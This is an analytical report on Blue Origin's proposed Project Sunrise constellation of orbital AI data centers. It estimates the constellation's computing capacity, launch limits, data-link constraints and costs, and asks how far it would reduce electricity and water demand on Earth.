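The chip counts assume Nvidia racks that hold 72 chips and draw about 120 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rack's memory, ordinary processors and network equipment. In the 100-kilowatt case, the constellation would hold as many chips as 43,000 of these racks. If they were all B200s, together they could perform at most about 7 billion trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

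A satellite with 1 megawatt of IT power would need to generate about 1.4 megawatts, far more than anything in orbit generates today. The International Space Station has the most powerful solar arrays ever flown, and they produce somewhat over 200 kilowatts.

### Chips, faults and missing satellites

Even if Blue Origin announced the constellation's power level, its computing capacity would remain uncertain, partly because capacity also depends on the age of the chips. Nvidia's B200 does about 60% more computing per joule than the H100, which came out two years earlier. If efficiency kept rising at that pace and Blue Origin replaced each satellite after five years, the constellation would contain chips of every age up to five years. It would then do only about 59% as much computing as new chips using the same power.

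AI chips can often run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a company could roughly double its advertised operations per second by quoting the 8-bit figure, without adding hardware.

Radiation would cause more faults in orbit than on the ground. A charged particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory or corrupt a calculation. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, but other faults crash the computer or, worse, produce a wrong answer that nobody notices. An operator could catch these errors by running every job twice and comparing the results, but that would halve the computing capacity.

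Crashes are most disruptive when many chips work on one job, because a single failure can stop them all. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips on Earth, or about one every three hours. It still kept the chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time. If faults were five times as common in orbit, a job of that size would stop about every 37 minutes. Crashes would be much less disruptive for a chatbot running on one satellite, because a crash there would not affect the other satellites.

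Some chips would also fail permanently. If 5% failed each year, a satellite would have about 77% of its chips left after five years, and an average of 88% over its life. Satellites at 500 km would lose another 5% of their yearly computing if their chips paused in the Earth's shadow.

The number of satellites could have the largest effect. A tenth of the constellation, at 100 kilowatts per satellite, would have 516 megawatts of IT power, or about 430 megawatts on average after losses from failed chips and eclipses.

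The FCC could also limit the number of satellites by restricting which orbits it approves. According to SpaceNews' *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race*, Blue Origin's orbital planes would be 5 to 10 km apart in altitude. If the FCC set the same 1,002 km ceiling for Blue Origin as for SpaceX, and the company put one plane at each altitude, planes 10 km apart with 300 satellites each would hold only about 15,300 satellites, or 1.5 gigawatts at 100 kilowatts per satellite. All 51,600 would still fit if the planes were 5 km apart and held more satellites each.

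### What competitors have disclosed

Competitors' plans suggest which power levels are realistic. The table shows what Project Sunrise's total would be if its satellites matched each design.

| Design | Power for computing | Total for 51,600 satellites | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | Up to 0.7 kW for its main chip | 36 MW | Flown in 2025 |
| Google's next satellites | About one rack, or 10 to 120 kW | 0.5 to 6.2 GW | Planned for 2029 |
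| Nvidia and SpaceX computer | Roughly 120 kW, estimated from 72 chips | 6.2 GW | Planned for 2027 |
| Starcloud-3 | At most 200 kW | 10.3 GW | Planned |

Google's figure is the most relevant to Blue Origin, whose New Glenn rocket would launch Google's satellites. Each satellite would have "roughly the capacity of a data center rack", according to an Engadget report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers* (2026). The range in the table is wide because racks differ so much in power. EconoTimes reports that the launch is planned for the first quarter of 2029. The only Suncatcher satellite flown so far carries four chips.

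Starcloud has proposed designs of very different sizes. Its 2024 white paper described a 5-gigawatt data center with solar panels and radiators about 4 km on each side. The physics is plausible, since 16 square kilometers of panels would supply 4.8 gigawatts at 300 watts of IT power per square meter. By February 2026 the company was instead asking the FCC to approve up to 88,000 separate satellites. In March it described Starcloud-3, a planned satellite with 200 kilowatts of power and a mass of about 3 tons. So far it has flown only a 60 kg satellite with one H100.

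SpaceX has described its ambitions mainly as total power. In February 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity annually. Each year's addition would be nearly twenty times Project Sunrise's total in the 100-kilowatt case.

Szondy gives the length of SpaceX's Starmind satellites as 70 to 75 meters, which allows only a rough guess at their power. A solar array 70 meters long and 5 meters wide could supply about 100 kilowatts of IT power in constant sunlight. It would have to be about 47 meters wide to supply 1 megawatt. The 72-chip computer from Nvidia and SpaceX also suggests that each satellite's power is closer to 100 kilowatts than to 1 megawatt.

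Even the number of satellites and their power may not be enough to compare the computing capacity of two constellations. In an example layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), about half of the 998,240 satellites are in orbits inclined roughly 30 degrees to the equator. The lower group, at about 700 km, would spend between 24% and 36% of every orbit in the Earth's shadow. Those satellites would need large batteries to do as much computing as satellites of equal IT power in dawn-dusk orbits.

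### Power per ton

A satellite's weight determines how many fit on a rocket, so engineers look at its specific power, its power divided by its mass. Musk's target is 100 kilowatts per metric ton, or 10 kg of satellite for every kilowatt of computing. That 10 kg has to include the solar array, radiators, chips, structure, thrusters and radiation shielding.

Starcloud-3 would reach about 67 kilowatts per ton. In a study of a 1-megawatt satellite, Turyshev expects 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, or only 17 to 29 kilowatts per ton. The tether-based design is lighter per kilowatt than any of these, at 200 kilowatts per ton, but it exists only on paper.

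Flown hardware is closer to Turyshev's estimate. Google estimates that a Starlink v2 mini generates about 28 kilowatts. The satellite weighs roughly 600 to 800 kg, so it generates 35 to 47 kilowatts per ton before losses and overhead, but it doesn't carry racks of AI chips or the radiators to cool them. Starcloud-1's chip draws the equivalent of about 12 kilowatts per ton of satellite, though a small test satellite is not built to save weight.

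Musk's figure is therefore best read as a target. A satellite could plausibly reach it with very thin solar panels, light radiators and little shielding, but 20 kilowatts per ton is a safer assumption for the first generation of satellites.

### What New Glenn can carry

In its application, Blue Origin describes New Glenn as "capable of delivering 70 metric tons into orbit". The version that has flown, called the 7×2 after the number of engines on its two stages, can carry 45 tons to low orbit. The 70-ton figure is for the 9×4, a larger version that Blue Origin announced in November 2025 and is still developing. The 9×4 will need a new launch pad.

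Both figures are also too high for Project Sunrise's orbits. A rocket launched eastward from Florida gains about 410 meters per second from the Earth's rotation. A sun-synchronous orbit runs slightly against that rotation, so the rocket loses the benefit and must use more fuel. The Delta IV Heavy, a retired American rocket, could carry 28.8 tons to a low orbit but only 23.6 tons to a polar one. If New Glenn lost the same share, the 7×2 could carry about 37 tons to a low polar orbit and the 9×4 about 57. Climbing from there to 1,800 km would take about another 800 meters per second, from either the rocket or the satellites' own thrusters.

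The launch site is another obstacle. New Glenn's pad at Cape Canaveral normally serves orbits inclined 28 to 57 degrees to the equator, well short of the 97 to 104 degrees Blue Origin wants. Rockets can reach polar orbits from Florida by flying south along the coast, but the turn uses extra fuel. Blue Origin also plans to launch from Vandenberg in California, which has open ocean to the south, but it has not built a pad there.

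The following table shows how many launches it would take to put up 51,600 satellites of 100 kilowatts each.

| Specific power | Mass per satellite | At 70 tons per launch | At 57 tons (9×4, estimated) | At 37 tons (7×2, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW per ton | 1 ton | 740 | 910 | 1,400 |
| 20 kW per ton | 5 tons | 3,700 | 4,500 | 7,000 |
| 10 kW per ton | 10 tons | 7,400 | 9,100 | 13,900 |

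Even these figures assume that each rocket carries as much weight as it can lift. Folded solar arrays and radiators are bulky, so the satellites might fill the nose of the rocket before they reached its weight limit.

### New Glenn's record

New Glenn has flown three times. It reached orbit on its first flight, in January 2025, but lost its booster, the reusable first stage. That November it launched two small Mars probes for NASA, and the booster landed on a ship. On April 19, 2026, Blue Origin reused a booster for the first time, but the rocket failed to put its satellite into the intended orbit, as Fortune (2026) reported. None of the payloads weighed close to 45 tons.

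On May 28, 2026, the next New Glenn exploded on its pad during an engine test, a week before its planned launch. Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, blamed an engine's main oxygen valve, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). The explosion badly damaged the only pad New Glenn could fly from. Repairs have been slow, and the company has missed its goal of returning to flight by the end of 2026 (Washenko, *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*, 2026). As of early November, it was aiming for January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026).

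New rockets often fail early on, so this record is weak evidence of how reliable New Glenn will be in the 2030s. It does show how far Blue Origin is from the launch rate Project Sunrise would need. Amazon, Google and NASA are also waiting for New Glenn.

### How launch limits computing capacity

Because satellites wear out, a constellation stops growing once new launches only replace old satellites. The largest IT power it can sustain is then

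launches per year × tons per launch × kilowatts per ton × satellite life in years

The table assumes that Blue Origin uses the larger New Glenn, carries 57 tons each time and replaces satellites after five years.

| Launches per year | IT power at 20 kW per ton | IT power at 100 kW per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70 MW | 340 MW |
| 50 | 290 MW | 1.4 GW |
| 165 | 940 MW | 4.7 GW |

SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 about 165 times in 2025, a one-year record for a single type of rocket. If Blue Origin matched that pace and used every flight for Project Sunrise, it could not quite sustain 5.16 gigawatts, even at Musk's target of 100 kilowatts per ton. At 20 kilowatts per ton, it would sustain just under 1 gigawatt.

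Sustaining the 1-megawatt case would take about 1,800 launches a year at Musk's target for power per ton, and about 9,000 at 20 kilowatts per ton. Nothing Blue Origin has announced would plausibly let New Glenn fly that often.

The limit on launches therefore makes the low end of the range more likely, at least for the 2030s. Blue Origin could raise that limit by making the satellites last longer, which would leave it with older chips, or by buying launches from other companies, though it mentions only New Glenn in its application.

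SpaceX has a similar problem on a larger scale. It wrote in its Form S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that its goal of 100 gigawatts a year "will require thousands of launches per year". Its Starship rocket had reached orbit twice as of December 2026. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year approved or cleared across three sites. If each carried 100 tons, at 100 kilowatts per ton, they would add about 1.5 gigawatts a year.

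### What the data links allow

A satellite's computers are useful only if customers' data can reach them. In *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that communication limits orbital data centers more than power does. They note that links between the ground and a satellite typically carry tens to hundreds of gigabits per second, while the network inside a large data center can carry petabits, or millions of gigabits, per second.

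That comparison overstates the problem, because most data center traffic stays inside the building. Chips on the same satellite could exchange data as quickly as chips in a rack on Earth. The limits are the links between satellites and from the constellation to the ground.

The links between satellites limit the size of a job. Sun and colleagues put the best laser links at about 400 gigabits per second. A B200 chip can exchange data with the other chips in its rack at 14,400 gigabits per second, 36 times as fast. Work that needs chips to share data constantly would therefore have to stay on one satellite.

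The power of each satellite also affects how large a model it can run. A 20-kilowatt satellite with 12 B200 chips would have about 2 terabytes of fast memory, enough to run a language model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at 8-bit precision. A 1-kilowatt satellite could not power even one B200 and its supporting equipment. So a gigawatt divided among small satellites can do fewer kinds of work than a gigawatt in one building.

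Training the largest models would be the hardest job to move to orbit. A training run on 100,000 chips would need about 1,700 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, all regularly exchanging updates to the model. Sun and colleagues list large-model training among the jobs that suit orbit because the training data can tolerate delays on its way up from the ground, but the traffic between chips cannot tolerate such delays. Some methods greatly reduce that traffic. DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, lets groups of chips train separately and compare results only occasionally, which would suit satellites better.

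Google wants to solve the problem by flying its satellites a few hundred meters apart or less, because lasers can carry much more data over such short distances. If Blue Origin spaced its satellites evenly around each orbit, they would be at least 43 km apart. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so with the same equipment, a receiver would collect about 46,000 times less light at 43 km than at 200 meters. Blue Origin could group its satellites more closely, but it does not describe such clusters in the application's main text.

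For links from the ground, the amount of data matters most. The examples below use upload speeds that Sun and colleagues list: 20 megabits per second for an ordinary Starlink customer, 10 gigabits for a high-end commercial link and 100 gigabits for laser links that NASA is developing.

| Data to upload | At 20 Mb/s | At 10 Gb/s | At 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model, 1 terabyte | 4.6 days | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
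| Text for training a model, 60 terabytes | 9 months | 13 hours | 80 minutes |
| A video archive, 1 petabyte | 13 years | 9 days | 22 hours |

A text collection large enough to train a leading model could reach orbit in less than a day over a good link. Updating the satellites' software would also be manageable if Blue Origin sent a new model up once and let the satellites copy it to one another. Sending a 1-terabyte model separately to all 51,600 satellites over a single 10-gigabit link would take more than a year.

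A chatbot's answers would take up far less capacity. Suppose each of the 60 chips on a 100-kilowatt satellite produced 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each. The satellite would send down about 10 megabits per second, and the full constellation about 0.5 terabits per second. That is well below the 6 terabits per second that Blue Origin gives for TeraWave's upper layer, even if that figure is the total for the layer and not the speed of one link.

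Requests can be much longer than answers, though. An AI agent that works on a company's software may read thousands of lines of code to change a few. If customers sent up more than about eleven times as much text as they received, the total would exceed 6 terabits per second. Images and video would exceed that rate sooner. Clouds also block lasers, so a network that reaches the ground by laser needs stations in several places with different weather, or backup radio links.

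Sun and colleagues propose "semantic communication", in which the sender sends only the information a task needs. They cite work in which such methods reduced the data by up to 60%. That could help when a satellite only has to recognize what is in an image, but not when a customer needs an exact copy of a file.

Satellites that photograph the Earth collect more images than they can easily send down. An orbital data center could analyze the images and send only the results, but this would replace little of the computing that AI data centers on Earth do now.

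## Whether orbital computing would reduce demand for power and water on Earth

Project Sunrise would reduce demand for power and water on Earth only to the extent that it replaces computing on the ground rather than adding to it. The reduction would depend on the size of the constellation and the share of its computing that would otherwise be done on the ground.

### How much relief a full constellation could bring

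The electricity saved on Earth is

relief = orbital IT energy × share that displaces computing on Earth × PUE of the replaced site

Including PUE credits the satellites with the electricity that the replaced site would have used for cooling and other overhead.

At 100 kilowatts per satellite, the full constellation would supply 5.16 gigawatts. If it ran continuously, that would come to about 45 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 45 billion kilowatt-hours, a year. The table uses a PUE of 1.136, the 2030 average that *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects for American AI data centers. For water, it uses the US averages of a little under 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour on site and 1.2 at power plants.

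| Share that displaces computing on Earth | Electricity saved per year | Water saved on site | Water saved at power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 26 TWh | 10 billion liters | 31 billion liters |
| 100% | 51 TWh | 19 billion liters | 62 billion liters |

Nineteen billion liters is about what 46,000 American households use in a year, at 300 gallons a day each. The on-site water saving would be close to zero if the replaced buildings used dry cooling. In the top row, water use on Earth would rise slightly, because making propellant and launching the satellites would take roughly 2 to 3 billion liters a year.

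The table favors Project Sunrise by assuming that the computers run at full power all year. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers that answer users' requests to run at about 20% of their capability on average in 2030, because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours. An idle server draws about 20% of its maximum power, so average power draw would be at most 36% of the maximum. If the satellites did the same kind of work, they would replace at most about 18 TWh of electricity use on Earth a year, unless Blue Origin filled the quiet hours with jobs that can wait.

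The constellation may also be much smaller than 5.16 gigawatts. At 20 kilowatts per ton and 165 New Glenn launches a year, Blue Origin could sustain about 940 megawatts. That would save around 9 TWh a year even if all of it displaced computing on Earth.

### Relief compared with growth

In June 2026, Smith and colleagues updated the estimates of US data center electricity use that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had published in 2024.

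| Year | 2024 report | 2026 update | 51 TWh as a share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh | About 168 TWh | 31% |
| 2024 | – | 192 TWh | 27% |
| 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 464 TWh | 11% |
| 2030 | – | 649 TWh | 8% |

The 2030 figure could range from 521 to 843 TWh, depending mainly on how many AI chips companies install and how hard they run them. In the central forecast, data centers' electricity demand grows by about 92 TWh a year between 2028 and 2030. If the full Project Sunrise replaced computing on Earth one for one, it would therefore offset less than seven months of that growth.

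Blue Origin could not complete the constellation by 2030, and demand is likely to be higher by the time it could. The research firm BloombergNEF expects data centers to use about 12% of US electricity in 2030 and 20% in 2035, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, projects 9% to 17% for 2030.

Forecasters disagree more about the rest of the economy. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects total US electricity use to grow by a little over 420 TWh in five years. Smith and colleagues forecast that data centers alone will add about 415 TWh from 2025 to 2030, which would account for nearly all of that growth. But they compare their figure with an industry forecast in which everything else adds another 926 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Cutting demand by 51 TWh would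 matter more to the grid in the IEA's forecast than in the industry's.

Matching the growth in US data center demand would take far more satellites than Blue Origin has proposed. Turyshev calculates that covering the increase the laboratory projected in 2024 for the years 2023 to 2028 would take 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, not counting spares.

### What decides the share

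The displaced share depends on what is holding back computing on Earth. Suppose the satellites add a modest amount of computing to the market and its price falls. Some customers then buy more, and some builders on Earth build less. In a simple model of supply and demand,

share displaced = supply elasticity on Earth / (supply elasticity on Earth + demand elasticity)

The share of orbital computing that displaces computing on Earth depends on how customers and builders respond to lower prices. If a 1% lower price makes customers buy 1% more and builders on Earth supply 1% less, half of the orbital computing displaces computing on Earth. If waits for grid connections limit construction regardless of price, a lower price doesn't reduce the supply on Earth, so orbital computing displaces none of it.

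Blue Origin's case for orbital data centers starts from a shortage of power and sites on Earth. But while that shortage lasts, customers would probably use the satellites in addition to every data center on Earth that can get power, so the satellites would do little to relieve the grid until the shortage eased.

If chips rather than power are in short supply, each chip launched into orbit is one that nobody can install on Earth. Close to 100% of the orbital computing would then replace computing on Earth, so the satellites would not provide the other benefit Blue Origin promises, an increase in the world's total computing. Both shortages exist now. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes slow grid connections and a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips, and the agency expects the memory shortage to last at least through the end of 2027. *Will We Really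 Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by the research nonprofit Forethought, suggests that chips may be the tighter limit by the time launches become cheap.

Recent history suggests that demand for computing rises strongly when it gets cheaper. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Price is only part of the reason, since AI models also became more capable. But if Blue Origin did make computing much cheaper, as it claims it will, customers would probably use more of it, so a smaller share of orbital computing would replace computing on Earth.

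### Which tasks could move

Orbital data centers can reduce demand for power and water on Earth only by taking over work that satellites can do. The consultancy BCG estimates that 40% to 45% of the AI data center market in 2030 will be work that can wait, such as generating documents and video in batches, reviewing contracts and translating in bulk. It expects orbital data centers to win 10% to 15% of the market by 2040, including work for governments that want to keep data off foreign networks.

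BCG seems too cautious in wanting to leave chatbots on Earth because of signal delays. A signal takes only about 12 milliseconds to travel straight up to 1,800 km and back, while a chatbot often takes seconds to write an answer. Relaying the signal through other satellites would add to the delay, but users would seldom notice.

Sources disagree more about whether training large models could move to orbit. Naser and colleagues list it among the jobs that companies could move, while BCG and Forethought expect it to stay on Earth, at least at first, because the chips have to exchange so much data. Smith and colleagues estimate that training took about 35% of the power used by AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030. If they are right, losing the training market would matter less to an orbital operator over time.

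### When orbit could compete on cost

Even suitable jobs will stay on Earth if orbit costs too much. Turyshev's *Orbital Data Centers*, from the spring of 2026, sets out the conditions under which satellites could compete with data centers for customers on the ground. The main condition is

(launch cost + building cost, per kg) × kg per kilowatt + links and operations per kilowatt ≤ infrastructure cost on Earth per kilowatt

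The right-hand side covers the building, electrical equipment and cooling, which Turyshev puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of IT power. It excludes chips because both kinds of data center need them.

The weight estimate comes from a model of a 1-megawatt satellite in nearly constant sunlight. For each kilowatt that reaches the computers, solar panels that generate 100 watts per kilogram add 16.9 kg. Radiators that run at 77°C and weigh 5 kg per square meter add 12.5 kg. The structure, engines, shielding and other parts add 5 to 30 kg, for a total of 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt.

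The table shows the limits the condition sets at 40 kg per kilowatt, excluding any spending on links or operations. The last column applies them to a New Glenn carrying 57 tons, the estimated capacity of the rocket's larger version to a low polar orbit.

| Infrastructure cost on Earth, per kW | Limit for launching and building, per kg | Limit for one full New Glenn, satellites included |
|---|---|---|
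| $10,000 | $250 | $14 million |
| $20,000 | $500 | $29 million |
| $40,000 | $1,000 | $57 million |

These limits are far below today's prices. SpaceX charges $74 million for a Falcon 9 launch that can carry 22 tons. That is about $3,360 per kilogram, excluding the cost of building the satellite. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers the limit by another $25 per kilogram.

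Turyshev's second condition concerns data transfer. A laser link to the ground with a peak speed of 200 gigabits per second would average only about 26, because the satellite is in view of a station about a fifth of the time, and clouds and transmission overhead reduce the average further. At that rate, a 100-kilowatt satellite could transfer about 148 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing, and a 1-megawatt satellite about 15.

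Turyshev therefore considers interactive services that depend heavily on users or storage on the ground to be poor candidates for orbit. Text chatbots seem to be an exception because their answers need only about 0.04 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. But the 148-gigabyte allowance holds only if a ground station is always free when the satellite passes. If all 51,600 satellites shared 100 ground links, the allowance would fall to about 0.3 gigabytes under Turyshev's scheduling formula. That is enough for a chatbot's answers but could be too little if customers uploaded long documents.

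The third condition is that the satellites last long enough to do the computing their owner paid for. For a constant yearly risk of losing a satellite, Turyshev multiplies the cost by

(yearly risk × years) / (1 − e^(−yearly risk × years))

Over five years, a 10% yearly risk of failure raises the cost per unit of computing delivered by 27%, and a 20% risk raises it by 58%. If chips on Earth also improve by 20% a year while those in orbit stay the same, the increase at 10% risk grows from 27% to 93%.

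The limits per kilogram are only a first test because they compare construction costs but not running costs. Five years of electricity for an AI data center on Earth would cost about $4,000 per kilowatt at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and including it would raise each limit by about $100 per kilogram. But the building on Earth may last 20 years and the satellite only five, so a fair comparison should count only a quarter of the building's cost. With both corrections, and ignoring interest, the limits become roughly $160 to $350 per kilogram, which is worse for orbit at the upper end.

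Turyshev concludes that orbital data centers could compete for customers on Earth only if the satellites are light and long-lived, launches are very cheap, and the jobs need little data from the ground. Suitable jobs include rendering video and running many versions of a simulation. The prospects are better for satellites that process images taken in space or add some computing to a communications network, but those uses would displace little computing on Earth.

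In a later paper on the physical limits, Turyshev finds that the technology will not be able to exploit the advantages of orbit for a long time, according to *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026).

### Other estimates and Blue Origin's cost claim

Other 2026 estimates are more hopeful about the future, but those that give a figure for today agree that orbit costs more.

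| Estimate | Cost in orbit compared with Earth | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | 2.5 to 3 times | Today |
| BCG | About 1.5 times | In about a decade, with lighter satellites and few failures |
| Forethought | 1.3 times | Launch at $250 per kg |
| Forethought | 0.9 times | Launch at $100 per kg, somewhat lighter hardware |
| Forethought | 0.8 times | Launch at $50 per kg, much lighter hardware |

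Forethought's figures compare an orbital data center with one on the grid over five years. They include the chips, which account for $25.6 billion of the $37.6 billion cost of a gigawatt on Earth. Since the chips cost the same in both places, including them makes the relative difference smaller. Without them, an orbital data center costs 1.9 times as much as one on Earth at a launch price of $250 per kilogram.

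Much of the disagreement comes from how much the satellites weigh per kilowatt. BCG says that launching a gigawatt at $1,500 per kilogram would cost about $30 billion, which implies 20 kg per kilowatt. That is half of what Turyshev assumes, and using the lower figure would double the limits in Turyshev's test.

Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, expect costs in space to match those on Earth in the late 2030s. But Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times more, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. On Forethought's figures, everything except the chips would have to cost about 300 times as much in orbit to make the total 100 times higher. The 100-fold figure is more plausible for a prototype, or for one part of the cost.

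None of these estimates currently supports Blue Origin's claim to the FCC that orbital data centers lower the marginal cost of computing capacity. The claim could become true in the 2030s if launch costs fell by a factor of about 15, to Forethought's break-even point of $100 per kilogram.

Forethought expects that price from SpaceX's Starship because both of its stages are designed to be reused. Blue Origin's New Glenn discards its upper stage, and Forethought reports that the company shelved its work on reusing it. Blue Origin's founder, Jeff Bezos, has been more cautious than the company's application. In October 2025, he predicted that data centers in space would cost less than those on Earth within the next couple of decades.

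### The case for avoiding the queue

Supporters can reply that orbital computing doesn't have to be cheaper if customers can't get power on Earth. Forethought notes that new data centers can wait years for a grid connection. Building a private gas plant doesn't always help, because orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are short of capacity. The IEA also calculates that a data center relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand.

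Local opposition to data centers is also growing. In October 2026, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium on them, according to DatacenterDynamics. A satellite needs no zoning permit and would not draw complaints from neighbors about noise or electricity bills. An AI company that expects to earn a lot from each chip might pay much more to start using it a year earlier.

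But orbital data centers face delays too. New Glenn is grounded, other customers have already booked flights on it, and Blue Origin wants the FCC to waive its launch deadlines. A data center that joined a five-year grid queue today would have power in late 2031, when Project Sunrise might still have few satellites or none. Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026) cites experts who think launch costs, engineering problems and limited satellite production could keep orbital data centers years from commercial use.

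Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, has called data centers in space uneconomic, and Bill Ray of the research firm Gartner is another prominent skeptic. Garman's company rents out computers in data centers on Earth, so it has an interest in the outcome. But launch cost is the main obstacle in most of these estimates, and the optimists' forecasts depend on it too.

### Cheaper ways to the same relief

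Companies can build data centers on Earth that strain neither the grid nor the water supply, but Blue Origin compares orbital computing with data centers that strain both.

Dry cooling is the simplest way to reduce data centers' water use. Companies can install it now, and it would save nearly all of the water used on site. It would add about 5 TWh a year to the electricity use of data centers as large as the full constellation if it used an extra 0.11 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of computing, as at Google's dry-cooled site in Nevada.

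A data center on Earth with its own solar panels and batteries is the closest equivalent to a satellite in how it gets electricity. It would draw nothing from the grid and, with dry cooling, would need almost no water. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing at such a site would cost $42.5 billion over five years. That is 13% more than on the grid, but less than the $48.2 billion for orbit with launches at $250 per kilogram.

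The drawback is that replacing the full constellation would take about 83 square kilometers of solar panels in a sunny desert, and two to three times that much land once the gaps between panels are included. That could provoke the same local opposition that supporters of orbital computing hope to avoid.

Data centers on Earth could use spare capacity on existing grids without needing new land. Grids are built to meet demand on the few hottest or coldest days of the year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that agrees to cut its use on those days could get a connection sooner, and the IEA recommends that grid operators offer such deals. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take on about 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers gave up 0.25% of their electricity over a year. That is almost 15 times the IT power of the full constellation.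 The estimate accounts for power plant capacity but not for every local bottleneck in the power lines.

Older data centers also waste a lot of electricity. Smith and colleagues estimate that the average PUE of all US data centers was 1.45 in 2024, compared with 1.145 for those running AI. If all of them had matched the AI sites, they would have used about 40 TWh less, nearly as much as the full constellation could save. Achieving that saving would be hard because much of the waste is in small server rooms with many owners.

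### Where the relief would be felt

Strain on grids and water supplies is local, so a national saving may not help the places that need it most. Data centers already account for a larger share of electricity demand in Virginia and Texas than in the country as a whole. A town near an existing data center would gain little from Project Sunrise, because the satellites would mostly replace data centers that have not been built yet. Companies would also choose which projects to cancel, probably starting with the most expensive or most delayed ones rather than those in the driest places.

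The water saved would depend on which data centers companies canceled. A 100-megawatt data center that used as much water per kilowatt-hour as Microsoft's site in Arizona would consume about 2 billion liters a year. Canceling ten of these would save as much water on site as canceling data centers that matched the full constellation's IT power and used water at the national average rate, though the ten would have less than a fifth of that power. Canceling dry-cooled data centers in Ohio would leave no more water in Arizona's rivers and aquifers. The water saved at power plants might be in a different river basin from the data center, because electricity can travel hundreds of kilometers.

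Some communities may not want demand for power and water to fall. According to EPRI (2026), large new customers can lower average electricity prices by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, if they pay for the equipment they need. A region with spare power and plenty of water could therefore lose money if a data center went to orbit instead, and the move would not relieve a crowded grid elsewhere.
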